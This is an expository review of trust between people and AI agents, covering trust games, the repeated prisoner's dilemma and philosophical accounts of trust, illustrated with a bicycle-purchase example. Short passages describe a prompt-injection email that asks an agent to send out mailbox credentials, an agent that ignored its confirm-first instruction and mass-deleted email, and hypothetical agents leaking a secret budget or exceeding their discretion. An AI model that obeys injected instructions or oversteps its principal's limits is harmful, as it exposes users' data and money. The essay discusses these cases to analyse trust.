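# Trust between AI agents and humans in mixed multi-agent settings: when it is warranted and how it is misplaced

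## The settings and the basic terms

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal rather than only answering questions. Most AI agents today run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it is given. *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce* (Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model's text leads to action. The model receives the user's request along with other material, such as standing instructions, the user's profile or records of earlier exchanges. Its output may contain a reply to the user, a call to a tool (software outside the model), or both. Running the tool might send a search query, open a file or place an order with a shop.

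An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A counterparty is the person or agent on the other side of a deal or game, who acts for someone else. A setting is mixed when people and AI agents both make choices in it and the result for each depends on what the others do. A warehouse where robots route parcels among themselves has many agents but is not mixed. It becomes mixed once a foreman can override a route and the robots have to plan for that.

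Trust arises in these settings because no participant can check everything. Roughly, to trust another party is to expect it to do what it is being counted on to do, although it might not. The party that trusts is the trustor, and the party it trusts is the trustee. Either can be a person or a machine.

In a simple example, Ana wants a used bicycle and gives a purchasing agent a budget, a list of what she needs and authority to buy. A seller agent, acting for the bicycle's owner, offers one for $400 and describes the frame as sound. If the description is accurate, the bicycle is worth $500 to Ana and the purchase leaves her $100 better off. If the frame has a crack, she has paid $400 for $150 worth of parts. Ana's agent cannot see the bicycle itself, but it can send a mechanic to inspect it first for $30.

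The agent can buy based on the description, pay for the inspection, or leave the bicycle alone, and each choice is sometimes right. Always inspecting means spending Ana's money to check honest sellers, but an agent that never inspects will eventually buy a cracked frame. The owner probably knows whether the frame is cracked and collects $400 from a sale either way, at least if Ana cannot get a refund and no later buyer hears about it.

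### Who trusts whom

Ana depends first on her own agent. She needs it to be competent and to stay within her instructions. Stewart Gloster and colleagues describe a case in which an agent failed its own user without any counterparty being involved. Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence lab, had instructed her agent to confirm before acting on her email. Her inbox was so large that the agent failed to attend to the instruction and started deleting messages en masse.

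Someone else's agent poses another problem. Suppose Ana skips her purchasing agent and questions the seller agent herself. The seller agent may work perfectly and still leave her with a bad bicycle, because it follows its owner's instructions. Evidence that it is competent therefore does little to reassure her.

AI agents depend on people too. Ana's agent relies on her to mean what she typed. It also has to tell her messages apart from everyone else's, which an attacker can exploit. In an example from Stewart Gloster and colleagues, an email contains an instruction to pause the current task and send the mailbox credentials to an outside address. An agent that processes the email may mistake the instruction for a request from its user and comply. This weakness is known as prompt injection. And if the bicycle's owner wrote to Ana's agent directly, the agent would have to decide how far to believe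 a human counterparty.

Two AI agents may also work on the same team. Ana's purchasing agent could send a second agent to collect prices from a dozen sites, then use the figures without collecting them again. Both act for Ana, so the risk is error or tampering. The purchasing agent and the seller agent, by contrast, have a conflict of interest even when both work well.

In *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust*, Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026) say that a human, an agent or a whole team can be the trustor, and any of them can be the trustee. They call it "natural trust" when the trustor is human and "artificial trust" when it is an artificial agent. Researchers have covered these pairings unevenly. Organisational psychologists study trust among people in teams, and computer scientists who work on multi-agent systems study trust among software agents. Specialists in human-computer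 interaction study people and machines together, but they typically measure only the person's trust in the machine. The best-developed work on people and AI therefore largely leaves out questions such as when an agent should believe an email. According to Tielman and colleagues, the three fields often do not communicate.

### How far people already delegate

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) presents a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 40% of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion reported that they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that the survey ran from 4 May to 8 June and drew 1,719 responses from 97 nations. It also gives lower figures for individual functions, with 12% of all respondents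 scaling agents in IT and 3% in manufacturing. Respondents were describing their own employers, and "scaling" can mean many different things.

Shoppers have delegated less to AI. Salesforce, a software company that sells shopping agents to retailers, surveyed consumers ahead of the 2026 holiday season. It found that 74% trusted recommendations from AI, but only 8% had let it make a purchase for them, according to TechRadar's *Black Friday 2026 could be the biggest shopping week ever seen* (2026). Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Η AI θα επηρεάσει αγορές αξίας 75,8 δισ. δολαρίων* (2026) reports that the survey covered over 2,500 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Of these, 73% were not yet ready to trust a personal agent with their credit card details, and 36% of those who already used such an agent had opened a separate card for it.

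Ana is therefore still unusual in letting her agent pay. She is more likely to meet an agent on the selling side. IT Masters Mag's *Cyber Week 2026* (2026) reports Salesforce's estimate that one in three retailers would have a shopping agent on their site for the week of Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Salesforce's estimates of how much agents matter deserve some caution because it has a product to sell. The gap between taking an agent's advice and letting it pay is harder to attribute to salesmanship, since a company selling agents would presumably prefer a smaller gap.

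### When the goal is not shared

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by the US National Academies, observes that most of the literature on trust in teams, AI and automation "assumes a shared goal". On that assumption, the trustor mainly has to judge how well the machine works. Tielman and colleagues' definition of a human-AI team also requires a shared goal, along with distinct roles and some interdependence among members. Ana and her purchasing agent form a team in this sense, but her agent and the seller agent do not. Both principals would like a sale at some price, but they differ over the price and may differ over how much the buyer should learn about the frame.

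The National Academies committee separates coordination from cooperation. Coordination concerns the timing and arrangement of joint decisions. In the bicycle sale, the two agents coordinate when they agree on Saturday at ten for the handover, which requires neither to give anything up. Cooperation is needed when the parties' own goals differ from the joint one and somebody has to forgo a benefit. A seller agent that discloses the crack cooperates at its principal's expense. Trust matters more in cooperation because it directly affects how the decision turns out. The committee therefore recommends that researchers describe a situation by its structure, commonly with a table showing two choices for each party and the outcome of every combination. The assumption that parties share goals fails most plainly in markets, but it can also fail in the military teams the committee had in mind, where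 a unit's goals may conflict with those of other units as new information emerges.

Economists have long studied such situations with games, small artificial tasks in which players earn money or points under fixed rules. Two of these games are especially relevant to trust.

### The trust game

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, introduced what they called the investment game and most later researchers call the trust game. Two players who do not know each other start with $10 each. The first, the sender, may pass any part of the $10 to the second, the receiver. The experimenter triples whatever the sender passes. The receiver then chooses how much to return, and the game is over. If the sender passes *s* and the receiver returns *r*, then

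- the sender ends with 10 − *s* + *r*;
- the receiver ends with 10 + 3*s* − *r*.

EconPort's *Investment Game*, a page in a university handbook of experimental economics, works through the case in which the sender passes all $10. The money triples to $30, leaving the sender with nothing and the receiver with $40. If the receiver returns $15, the sender finishes with $15 and the receiver with $25, both more than the $10 they started with. If the receiver returns nothing, they finish with $0 and $40. For any amount passed, the sender comes out ahead only if *r* is larger than *s*, that is, if the receiver returns more than a third of the tripled money.

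A purely selfish receiver returns nothing, because returning money leaves the receiver with less and there is no later round to make up the loss. A sender who foresees this passes nothing. Each then keeps $10, for a total of $20, although they could have shared $40.

People did not play that way in the 1995 experiment, which EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* summarises. Of 32 senders, 30 passed some money, including five who passed everything, and the average was $5.16. Receivers varied far more. Among the 28 whose senders had passed more than $1, twelve returned $1 or nothing and twelve returned more than they had been sent. Senders lost about 50 cents on average. Berg and colleagues then ran the game with new players, who first read a report of what the earlier 32 pairs had done. The average amount passed hardly changed, at $5.36, but senders now gained about $1.10 on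 average because receivers returned more. This is weak evidence that a known history makes receivers more reliable, because there were few pairs and the difference in returns was significant only at the 10% level.

The small loss in the first experiment was typical. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, cite a survey by the economist Colin Camerer, who judged a return to trust of around zero to be a fairly robust finding. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, pooled 162 replications of the game with more than 23,000 participants. The amount that senders passed depended partly on whether they were playing with a simulated counterpart, an early sign that results between people may not carry over to play with machines.

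A known weakness of the trust game as a measure of trust is that experimenters can see how much a sender passes but have to guess why. A sender might pass $5 in the hope of getting $7 back, or simply out of generosity. EconPort suggests comparing the trust game with a dictator game, where one player hands over money and the other makes no decision. The amount people give in the dictator game is a rough gauge of their generosity, and trust may account for anything more they pass in the trust game.

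Ana's agent is in the sender's position if it pays before anyone has seen the bicycle, because what Ana receives for the money then depends on the other side. But the 1995 experiment was deliberately designed to exclude protections that a bicycle buyer might use. The players were anonymous and met only once, so reputation could not work. They could not sign a contract or punish anyone, and the sender could not pay a third party to assess the receiver.

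### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the trust game only the sender takes a risk. The prisoner's dilemma puts both players at risk at once. Each chooses, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. A common set of payoffs, in points, looks like this:

| | Player B cooperates | Player B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
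| **Player A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A earns more by defecting whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 point by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The same holds for B, so two players who follow this reasoning get 1 point each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had cooperated. In a single round, trust does not change this, because an A who cares only about points does better to defect even when confident that B will cooperate.

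Repeating the game can make cooperation the better choice for A. Suppose that after every round there is a 60% chance of another, which makes 2.5 rounds on average, and that B cooperates until A defects, then defects in every later round. If A always cooperates, it can expect 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 points. If A always defects, it gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 6.5. Defecting gains A 2 points in the first round but loses it an expected 3 points over the later rounds.

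This depends on B being a conditional cooperator. If B always defects and A opens cooperatively, A gets nothing in the first round, then defects and gets 1 in each later round. A's total is 1.5 points, compared with 2.5 from defecting throughout. A therefore gains one point by opening cooperatively if B is a conditional cooperator and loses one if B is not, so A should do so only if B is at least as likely to be a conditional cooperator as not. What A should do here depends on trust, in the sense of a belief about the other player.

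A needs less trust in B when the relationship is likely to last longer. If the chance of another round rises to 90%, the game lasts ten rounds on average, and cooperating with a conditional cooperator earns A 30 points, against 14 for defecting. The possible gain is now 16 points while the possible loss is still one, so cooperating pays if the chance that B will reciprocate is more than one in seventeen. If the chance of another round is only 40%, defecting pays more even if A is certain that B would reciprocate. A fixed last round known to both players also undermines cooperation, at least if they care only about points and expect the same of each other. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

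A bicycle shop whose agent buys from the same seller agent every week is close to the 90% case. Ana is buying one bicycle and will probably never deal with this owner again, so future sales give the seller a reason to treat her fairly only if other buyers learn how this sale went.

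## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Suppose Ana skips the inspection and the frame turns out to be cracked. She has lost money, but whether anyone wronged her depends partly on whether she trusted someone or merely relied on something. Most philosophers who write about trust accept this distinction but disagree about what it consists in. If people can only rely on AI agents, Ana is mistaken to trust her purchasing agent, however well it works, and her trust should go to the people who built it.

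### Betrayal and disappointment

Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) is the usual starting point. Baier held that trusting people means depending on their goodwill, whereas relying on them may mean depending only on their habits, fear or self-interest. She wrote that those who trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Her example of mere reliance is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed but not let down.

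*Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative* (Donati, 2024) quotes an example by the philosopher Katherine Hawley in which someone leaves a precious vase with a friend, who carelessly breaks it. The owner may feel betrayed and demand an apology. If a shelf collapses under the same vase, the owner may be upset but cannot sensibly demand an apology from it. A thermostat, unlike a shelf, acts without supervision, switching the heating on when its sensor registers a drop in temperature. Yet someone who wakes up in a cold house has no more of a grievance against the thermostat than the vase's owner has against the shelf, so acting without supervision is evidently not enough to make betrayal possible.

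People can trust a colleague or merely rely on one. In another of Hawley's examples, from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, a person reliably brings too much lunch to work. A co-worker who has come to count on the leftovers will be disappointed on a day when there are none, but has no grounds for complaint. The co-worker would have grounds if the person had promised to bring lunch for two.

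The negotiating agent is harder to classify. Suppose Ana tells her purchasing agent that she would pay up to $450 and that it must keep this figure secret, but the agent discloses it to the seller agent. Ana may well feel betrayed, but that does not prove that the agent betrayed her. When people fail by accident, betrayal is the wrong thing to feel, as Karen Jones has argued in an objection to one account of trust (reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*). An agent that lost track of one instruction among many seems to have failed by accident. If the maker had secretly designed the agent to favour sellers, Ana would have good reason to feel betrayed by the maker rather than by the agent.

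Baier's phrase also has a middle term, being let down, which most later writers ignore, according to *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*. That term seems to fit Ana's case best. She gave the agent an instruction in words, and it went on as if it had accepted the instruction, which a thermostat cannot do. To decide whether the agent let her down or only malfunctioned, we need to know what a trustee has to be like.

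### What the accounts ask of a trustee

Baier's own answer, that trust is reliance on another's goodwill, faces two well-known difficulties. We seem to trust strangers without assuming they wish us well. A confidence trickster also relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim, so reliance on goodwill is not enough for trust.

Russell Hardin's "encapsulated interest" account bases trustworthiness on self-interest. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, trustworthy people want to maintain their relationship with the trustor and therefore make the trustor's interests part of their own. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has the same logic, since a good chance of another round gives the players a reason to cooperate. The encyclopedia offers the counterexample of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well only because he wants them around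 to fantasise about. He has a real interest in the relationship and behaves consistently, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew why he employed them. The seller agent does not even meet Hardin's condition, because the interest in maintaining the relationship belongs to its principal, the bicycle's owner, who profits from repeat business. A bicycle shop that buys every week may have grounds to trust the owner, with the agent as the owner's instrument.

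Hawley dropped the requirement of a motive. On her account, to trust people to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it, whatever their motive. Commitments can be explicit or implicit, and can come with a role. This account explains the lunch example and distinguishes distrust from merely deciding not to rely on someone. Someone who avoids asking a busy colleague for help does not distrust her, because distrust would require believing that she has a commitment to help and refusing to rely on her to meet it.

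Andrew Kirton's counterexample, also in the Stanford encyclopedia, concerns an enlisted sailor whose ship had sunk. The rescuers had a duty to pick up officers first, but the officers were relatively safe in lifeboats while enlisted men struggled in the water. The sailor trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty, and he felt betrayed when they followed it. If that was trust, people can trust others to act against a commitment.

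An AI agent could satisfy Hawley's account more easily than Baier's, because it would need a commitment but would not need to wish Ana well. A purchasing agent has a role, and it can produce the sentence "I will ask before I pay". Hawley's account leaves open whether producing that sentence commits the agent or only the company that offers the agent to the public.

C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes a form of trust that consists in no longer asking whether something will do its job. A climber who trusts a rope stops thinking about its reliability, and a person who trusts an online calendar simply goes to whatever appointments it lists. An essay in the New Statesman (2021) likens this to the way people treat their own memory and hands, and describes it as lowering "the barrier of monitoring, challenging and checking". This form of trust requires the least of the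 trustee, which needs no motives or commitments, so an AI agent easily qualifies. The attitude saves effort, but the Prindle Institute, introducing an interview with Nguyen, warns that people who trust their devices in this way put themselves at the mercy of large corporations without noticing how vulnerable they have become.

On Nguyen's account, Ana stops trusting the seller agent as soon as she sends a mechanic. Other philosophers are less strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a trustor can do some monitoring, but that beyond some threshold more monitoring means less trust.

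Organisational researchers have been less concerned with what can count as a trustee than with what trustors look for in one. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed the most influential model in 1995. It has three parts, which Tielman and colleagues define as follows:

- Ability is the set of skills the trustee has in the domain concerned.
- Benevolence is the extent to which the trustor believes that the trustee will act for the trustor's benefit.
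- Integrity is the trustor's perception that the trustee adheres to principles with which the trustor identifies.

In the model, these are reasons for trust. Trust itself is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions in the expectation that the party will do a particular thing. The model also includes the fact that some trustors are more inclined to trust than others, whatever the trustee is like.

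On this model, Ana needs different qualities from the two agents. Her purchasing agent mainly needs ability, since its maker is supposed to have built in benevolence, in whatever sense an agent can have it. The seller agent has no benevolence toward her and is not meant to have any, so greater ability makes her position worse unless it also has the integrity not to lie about the frame. A single score for how much someone trusts "AI" would hide these differences. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, likewise separate trust in a system's performance from moral trust in it. In the model they describe, moral trust covers whether the system follows moral norms and whether it is sincere. They think sincerity matters more now that language models have a reputation for producing false statements.

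Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone developed their account of trust with artificial agents in mind and set it out at book length in *Trust Theory* (2010). In their account, the trustor has a goal and believes that the trustee can and will do something that would achieve it. The trustor also believes that it needs the trustee or would do better with its help. These beliefs vary in strength, so a program can store them as numbers and revise them as evidence comes in. Castelfranchi and Falcone also distinguish evaluating a trustee from deciding to rely on it and from handing over the task. Ana could think well of the seller agent but decide that the risk is still too large and buy nothing.

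This account requires only that the trustee can and will perform. When the trustee is a person, the belief that they will perform includes beliefs about their intentions, but when it is software, the belief may concern only how the software behaves. Jones uses the term "risk-assessment views" for accounts that treat trust as a judgement about risk and ignore the trustee's reasons. Critics complain that such views erase the difference between trust and reliance. An engineer may see erasing that difference as an advantage, while the sceptics see it as the central mistake.

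### The sceptical argument

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, was responding to an expert group of the European Commission that had called for trustworthy AI and had included the technology itself among the things to be trustworthy. He lists five components of trust between people. The trustor has confidence in the trustee, believes the trustee competent and is vulnerable to what the trustee does. The trustee could betray the trustor. And the trustor believes that the trustee will act from goodwill or from a commitment to the relationship. Ryan grants that AI systems can satisfy the first three. His case against trusting them rests on the other two, and it comes to this:

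1. Trust differs from reliance in that the trustee must either feel goodwill toward the trustor or bear responsibility for meeting a commitment to the trustor.
2. AI systems feel no goodwill, because they feel nothing and nothing matters to them.
3. AI systems bear no responsibility, because they are not appropriate subjects of blame.
4. People can therefore rely on AI systems but cannot trust them. Trust belongs to the people and organisations that develop, deploy and use them.

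On this view, calling an AI system trustworthy is a category mistake, because an AI system is not the kind of thing that can be trustworthy. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* reaches the same conclusion about clinical systems. Ryan also thinks the mistake is harmful, because if people regard a product as trustworthy in its own right, the company behind it can more easily deny responsibility for what it does.

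**The first premise** draws the most objections, since several of the accounts above deny it. Nguyen's climber trusts a rope. Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, argues that people do trust inanimate objects, and that this is a problem for theories that rule it out. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, takes the most basic form of trust to be a stance that comes before justified belief and can extend to objects and to one's own senses. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp, whose position Donati summarises, keep the idea of obligation but derive it from function. On their view, an AI system is trustworthy to the extent that it has a strong disposition to do what its function requires, where the function comes from its designers' intentions or from the reliable performance that keeps it useful. The requirements vary with the system. A program that scores mortgage applicants may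 have to explain a rejection, whereas a diagnostic program may not have to give patients an explanation they could not follow.

In a related proposal, Mark Coeckelbergh suggested that people can have a "quasi-trust" in machines that appear to them as social partners. Ryan replies that people may say they trust such machines, but their trust is misplaced. This reply presupposes the first premise and so cannot support it. Ryan's examples support it better. Employees of a sexist boss who behaves himself only from fear of the law can predict his conduct well without trusting him. Conversely, parties to a peace treaty trust each other despite a bad record. These examples show that trust and prediction can differ, and that people often care about motives when they talk of trust, but not that they always do.

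Everett and colleagues describe a preprint in which participants accepted "I trust the AI" as a natural thing to say, but rejected the same sentence about the moon or a number. This evidence about how people use the word counts against the claim that trusting an AI is a category mistake, but it cannot show that an AI system deserves trust. Everett and colleagues treat that as a separate question.

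The second premise is about feeling. Ryan limited his argument to AI built for specific tasks, which he described as acting on criteria set by its designers. That description fits an agent running on a language model less well, because nobody needs to write it a rule about cracked bicycle frames. But wider competence does not give an agent feelings, so Ryan's central claim still applies. A more promising objection is that trust may not require feeling. Jones later argued that trustworthy people are competent and treat the fact that someone is counting on them as a compelling reason to act. One could test whether a purchasing agent takes more care when it learns that Ana needs the bicycle to get to work. A sceptic will answer that a change in output shows that the agent responds to the added sentence, and that this doesn't establish that it finds her need a compelling reason to act.

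Fabio Fossa, another sceptic whom Donati discusses, thinks machines lack the choice that trust requires. He argues that designers set a machine's purposes, so it cannot weigh its own goals against ours and decide to betray us. Herman Tavani's imaginary driverless car illustrates the point. In the example, Tavani's wife urgently needs a hospital, so he orders the car's robot driver to run a red light. The robot refuses because its job is to protect its passengers. Tavani says he would feel let down, but that it would be unfair to call the refusal a betrayal, since the robot's programming left it no free choice. A human buyer does not choose her employer's goals either, but Fossa could accept this and reply that she can still resign or take a bribe.

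The third premise faces a different objection. Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine learns and acts on its own, nobody has enough control over it to be fairly held to account. If he is right, the sceptics cannot say that we are really trusting the people behind the machine, because those people are not responsible for what it does. Ryan answers that firms owe the public safe products, however autonomous those products are. He notes that carmakers have accepted responsibility for self-driving vehicles, and suspects that if they could blame the software for a crash, they would release cars sooner and at greater risk to the public. This is a sound reason for holding firms liable, but it does not settle whether an AI agent could ever share the responsibility. Ryan would say it could not, because on his account a trustee must understand its relationship to the trustor.

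Jeff Buechner and Tavani tried to extend trust to machines as parts of larger networks. A passenger who gets bad service can resent the airline without resenting any one employee, and they argue that a person could similarly trust a network of people, groups and artificial agents. Ryan objects that an attitude toward the airline is not an attitude toward its parts, human or artificial. He makes the same point about eBay, whose users trust the company to guard against scams but merely rely on its website and algorithms.

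The conclusion is the part of the argument that fits Ana's case least well. One firm may have developed the language model, another may have built the purchasing agent around it, and a third may run the marketplace. Ana can trust each of them to take reasonable care, but none of them decided to disclose her $450 limit, and she can infer little from their good character about how this agent will handle that instruction. She needs an expectation about the agent itself. Tielman and colleagues describe separating trust in an agent from trust in the people behind it as an open problem in the field, and say that researchers have done little work on how one affects the other.

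### A place between persons and objects

Donati rejects both the sceptics' view and the view that trust in AI needs nothing beyond proper functioning, because both ignore the moral dimension of people's dealings with artificial agents. A thermostat that fails leaves a house uncomfortable, but a driverless car may have to act, under uncertainty, in ways that determine who gets hurt, and its passengers count on it to do so acceptably as well as to arrive. She concludes that artificial agents fall between human agents and inanimate objects, and that trust comes in degrees along that range.

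High stakes alone cannot support this argument, because a landmine kills people and nobody wants to call it a candidate for trust. Donati recognises this difficulty and replies that an autonomous weapon, unlike a landmine, assesses a situation and decides whether to engage a target. The case for an intermediate notion then depends on judgement, meaning that the system has discretion and others cannot be sure how it will use that discretion.

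Baier analysed trust as a three-part relation in which one party trusts another with something valued and gives them some discretion in looking after it. In her example, a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple is untrustworthy as a babysitter, even if she means well, because nobody entrusted her with the decor. A purchasing agent exceeds its discretion in the same way if it buys Ana a bicycle and adds an expensive insurance policy. We can say this of an agent without settling whether it means well, though we could hardly say it of a thermostat.

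A sceptic can accept this description and still reject the conclusion. Donati writes that developers must embed ethical principles in these systems, and Ryan would take that as proof that the moral burden lies with the developers. His answer to Matthias applies here too, since a maker's obligations do not shrink when its product makes more decisions independently. Donati offers her proposal as a direction for further work and does not say what would place an artificial agent higher or lower on the scale. Her strongest point is practical. When an agent has discretion, Ana has to ask how it will use that discretion when her interests conflict with someone else's, and she cannot learn this from its error rate on routine tasks.

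### What it means for an AI agent to trust

The same dispute arises when the agent is the trustor. In an example from Tielman and colleagues, an agent needs help and can ask either a person who is busy and far away or one who is nearby and idle. It makes sense for the agent to count on the second. Some researchers call this expectation or reliance rather than trust, because they think only humans trust. There is also a political worry, because people dislike the idea that a machine might classify them as untrustworthy, and an agent that distrusts people might overrule them when it should not. Tielman and colleagues keep the term "artificial trust" partly because it does not imply that the mechanism matches the human one.

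On the simplest, behavioural account, the more an agent stakes on another party's performance, the more it trusts that party. In the trust game, an agent that passes $8 trusts more than one that passes $2. A major advantage of this account is that it applies to people and machines alike, without requiring knowledge of their internal workings. But an agent might pass $5 because it was instructed to pass $5 to everyone, in which case we can't infer its view of the receiver from the amount. Everett and colleagues raise another difficulty: AI systems in the receiver's role are unlikely to value money as people do. The same doubt applies to an AI sender, which may stand to lose nothing. People also sometimes stake a great deal on someone they distrust. In Baier's example, shoppers keep buying from the local shop after a poisoning because they have nowhere else to go.

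Accounts of trust that require belief can handle both the fixed-sum agent and the captive shoppers. In her later lectures, *Trust*, Baier held that trust involves belief, feeling and will, and that the belief is about the trusted party's goodwill and competence. If trust needed all three, an AI agent would have to meet a demanding standard to count as trusting. Castelfranchi and Falcone's account requires only beliefs and goals, where beliefs can be any internal states that function as beliefs. Tielman and colleagues adopt a definition along these lines from Kok and Soh, which treats trust as a multidimensional hidden variable that connects past events to an agent's later choices about whether to rely on another agent under uncertainty.

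On that definition, researchers can test for trust by changing a seller's history and seeing whether the agent's choice changes. If Ana's agent pays a seller with fifty honest sales but sends a mechanic to one with three complaints, other things being equal, its choice depends on the seller's record. If it treats both alike, it may be relying on them without having formed a view of either. Researchers can also measure how far an agent trusts a source by how much it will give up to check the source's claim.

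Vulnerability is harder to attribute to a machine. Baier defined trust, as a first approximation, as accepted vulnerability to another's possible but unexpected ill will. When Ana's agent pays for a cracked bicycle, Ana loses the money, and the agent loses nothing unless its maker has given it some stake. Yet we readily describe a human purchasing officer as trusting a supplier, though she also spends someone else's money. She might lose her job, but the loss that makes her trust important is her employer's. For an agent to trust, then, it seems enough that something of value to its principal is at risk and that the agent takes the risk into account.

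Nguyen describes trust as an attitude in which a person stops questioning. An agent that never had the means to question an email cannot have stopped questioning it. If it follows an instruction hidden in the email, it probably relies on the sender without trusting them, though from outside its compliance looks like unquestioning trust.

### A working definition

The definition used from here on draws on several of these accounts. A trustor trusts a trustee with a task to the extent that it expects the trustee to perform the task and is therefore willing to let something of value to itself or its principal depend on the outcome, even though the trustee might fail. An expectation here is either a person's belief or any state of an AI agent that changes with evidence about the trustee and guides the agent's actions.

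Reliance is an action. Ana relies on the seller agent when she pays on the basis of its description, whatever she believes or feels about it. She might do this without trusting the agent, because it is selling the only bicycle in town and she needs one by Monday. She might also trust the agent but not rely on it, if she believes the description but buys a different bicycle because she prefers the colour. An experimenter who sees only the payment therefore cannot tell whether she trusts the agent.

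Trustworthiness is the trustee's actual ability and disposition to do what the trustor trusts it to do. The seller agent does not become more trustworthy when Ana comes to like it. It may also be trustworthy on some subjects and not others, for example accurate about delivery dates but evasive about frames. Ana's trust is warranted if it rests on evidence or incentives that track the agent's trustworthiness.

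The definition requires neither goodwill nor responsibility, so a person can trust an AI agent under it. Ryan would call much of this trust reliance, or a prediction that supports reliance. His warning still applies whichever word is used, because an AI agent can be trustworthy in this sense while every duty to compensate Ana lies with people and firms. The definition leaves open whether an agent can betray anyone, whether its internal states amount to beliefs in the full sense, and how trust and reliance are fundamentally related. Kelsall, who defends a commitment account, denies that trust is a form of reliance. The definition also leaves open whether Ana still trusts a seller who would lose a large deposit by cheating her, or whether the deposit has replaced trust.

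## When trust is warranted

Suppose Ana trusts the seller agent's description and pays. Whether her trust is reasonable doesn't depend on whether the frame turns out to be cracked. Writers on trust recognise this but use the same words for different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "warranted" both for trust based on good evidence and for trust placed in a trustworthy person. Many computer scientists treat "warranted" and "calibrated" as synonyms. Each of these ideas needs its own term, because Ana's trust could be poorly supported by evidence, placed in an untrustworthy agent, or badly calibrated, and these are different mistakes.

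### Grounds, trustees and averages

Trust is warranted when it rests on evidence or incentives that track the trustee's trustworthiness, and well placed when the trustee is in fact trustworthy. Calibration applies to a set of cases. A buyer's trust is calibrated when its strength matches how trustworthy the sellers are. If the buyer gives each of a hundred sellers a 90% chance of delivering as agreed, about ninety should do so.

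Trust can be warranted without being well placed. Suppose forty buyers have found a seller agent's descriptions accurate, but last night the owner ran short of money and told the agent not to mention cracks. Ana, a new buyer, is warranted in trusting the agent because such a record usually separates honest sellers from dishonest ones, but this time it misleads her. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, also separate trust that fits the trustor's evidence from trust in someone who deserves it. They think it ultimately matters more whether trust is deserved, but they study whether it fits the evidence because people have only their evidence to go on.

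If Ana trusts an honest seller because its agent writes charming messages, her trust is well placed but unwarranted, since she would have trusted a dishonest one just as readily if its agent wrote the same way.

A buyer can also be calibrated by accident. A purchasing program's maker might set its trust in every seller at 90% because the number looks sensible. If nine in ten sellers happen to be honest, the program is perfectly calibrated, but it has no evidence about any of them and gives the dishonest tenth the same 90%. If half the sellers cheated, it would be badly wrong. Another program might be miscalibrated but still able to tell good sellers from bad ones, giving 70% to sellers who perform 95% of the time and 30% to those who perform half the time. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes a similar point, that trust can be appropriate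 without being warranted, although warranted trust will mostly be appropriate.

Trust can also succeed by luck, even when the trustor has done everything right. J. Adam Carter gives an example in *On Behalf of a Bi-Level Account of Trust*. Inspector Pazzi is hunting an art thief and relies on a museum curator, Dr. Fell, who he knows has always been trustworthy. The thief turns out to be Fell's lover. Fell flips a coin to decide whether to betray Pazzi, and it lands in Pazzi's favour. Pazzi trusted competently and got the help he was counting on, but only because of the coin flip. Carter calls trust "apt" only when it succeeds because of the trustor's competence, so Pazzi's trust was not apt.

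Fell performed without being trustworthy, at least on that day. A trustworthy person can also fail to perform, as when a conscientious mechanic breaks a leg on the way to an inspection. A single outcome is therefore weak evidence of whether a trustee is trustworthy, and learning from experience requires a series of outcomes.

### Trust in a contract

Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg give the most detailed account of warranted trust in AI in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They hold that people always trust an AI system to do something in particular, which they call a contract. A contract can be implicit, and it need not concern accuracy. One contract could be "describe the frame correctly" and another "keep the buyer's limit secret". An AI system is trustworthy to a contract if it can maintain it. A person trusts the system if they see it as trustworthy to that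 contract and accept the risk of being wrong.

Stating the contract matters because overall performance can hide what a system is good for. Suppose a credit-scoring model is right only half the time. A loan officer then learns from an explanation of its behaviour that it is usually right about one group of applicants and usually wrong about another. Its accuracy is still 50%, but the officer can now rely on it for the first group. On this account, trusting a model to be correct means being able to tell when it will be correct.

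Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They give the example of a user who trusts a model because it has a polished interface. Polished interfaces and good models often go together because a large budget pays for both, but the interface doesn't improve the predictions. If somebody secretly damaged the model but not the interface, the user would trust the model as much as before. That trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent and never fails.

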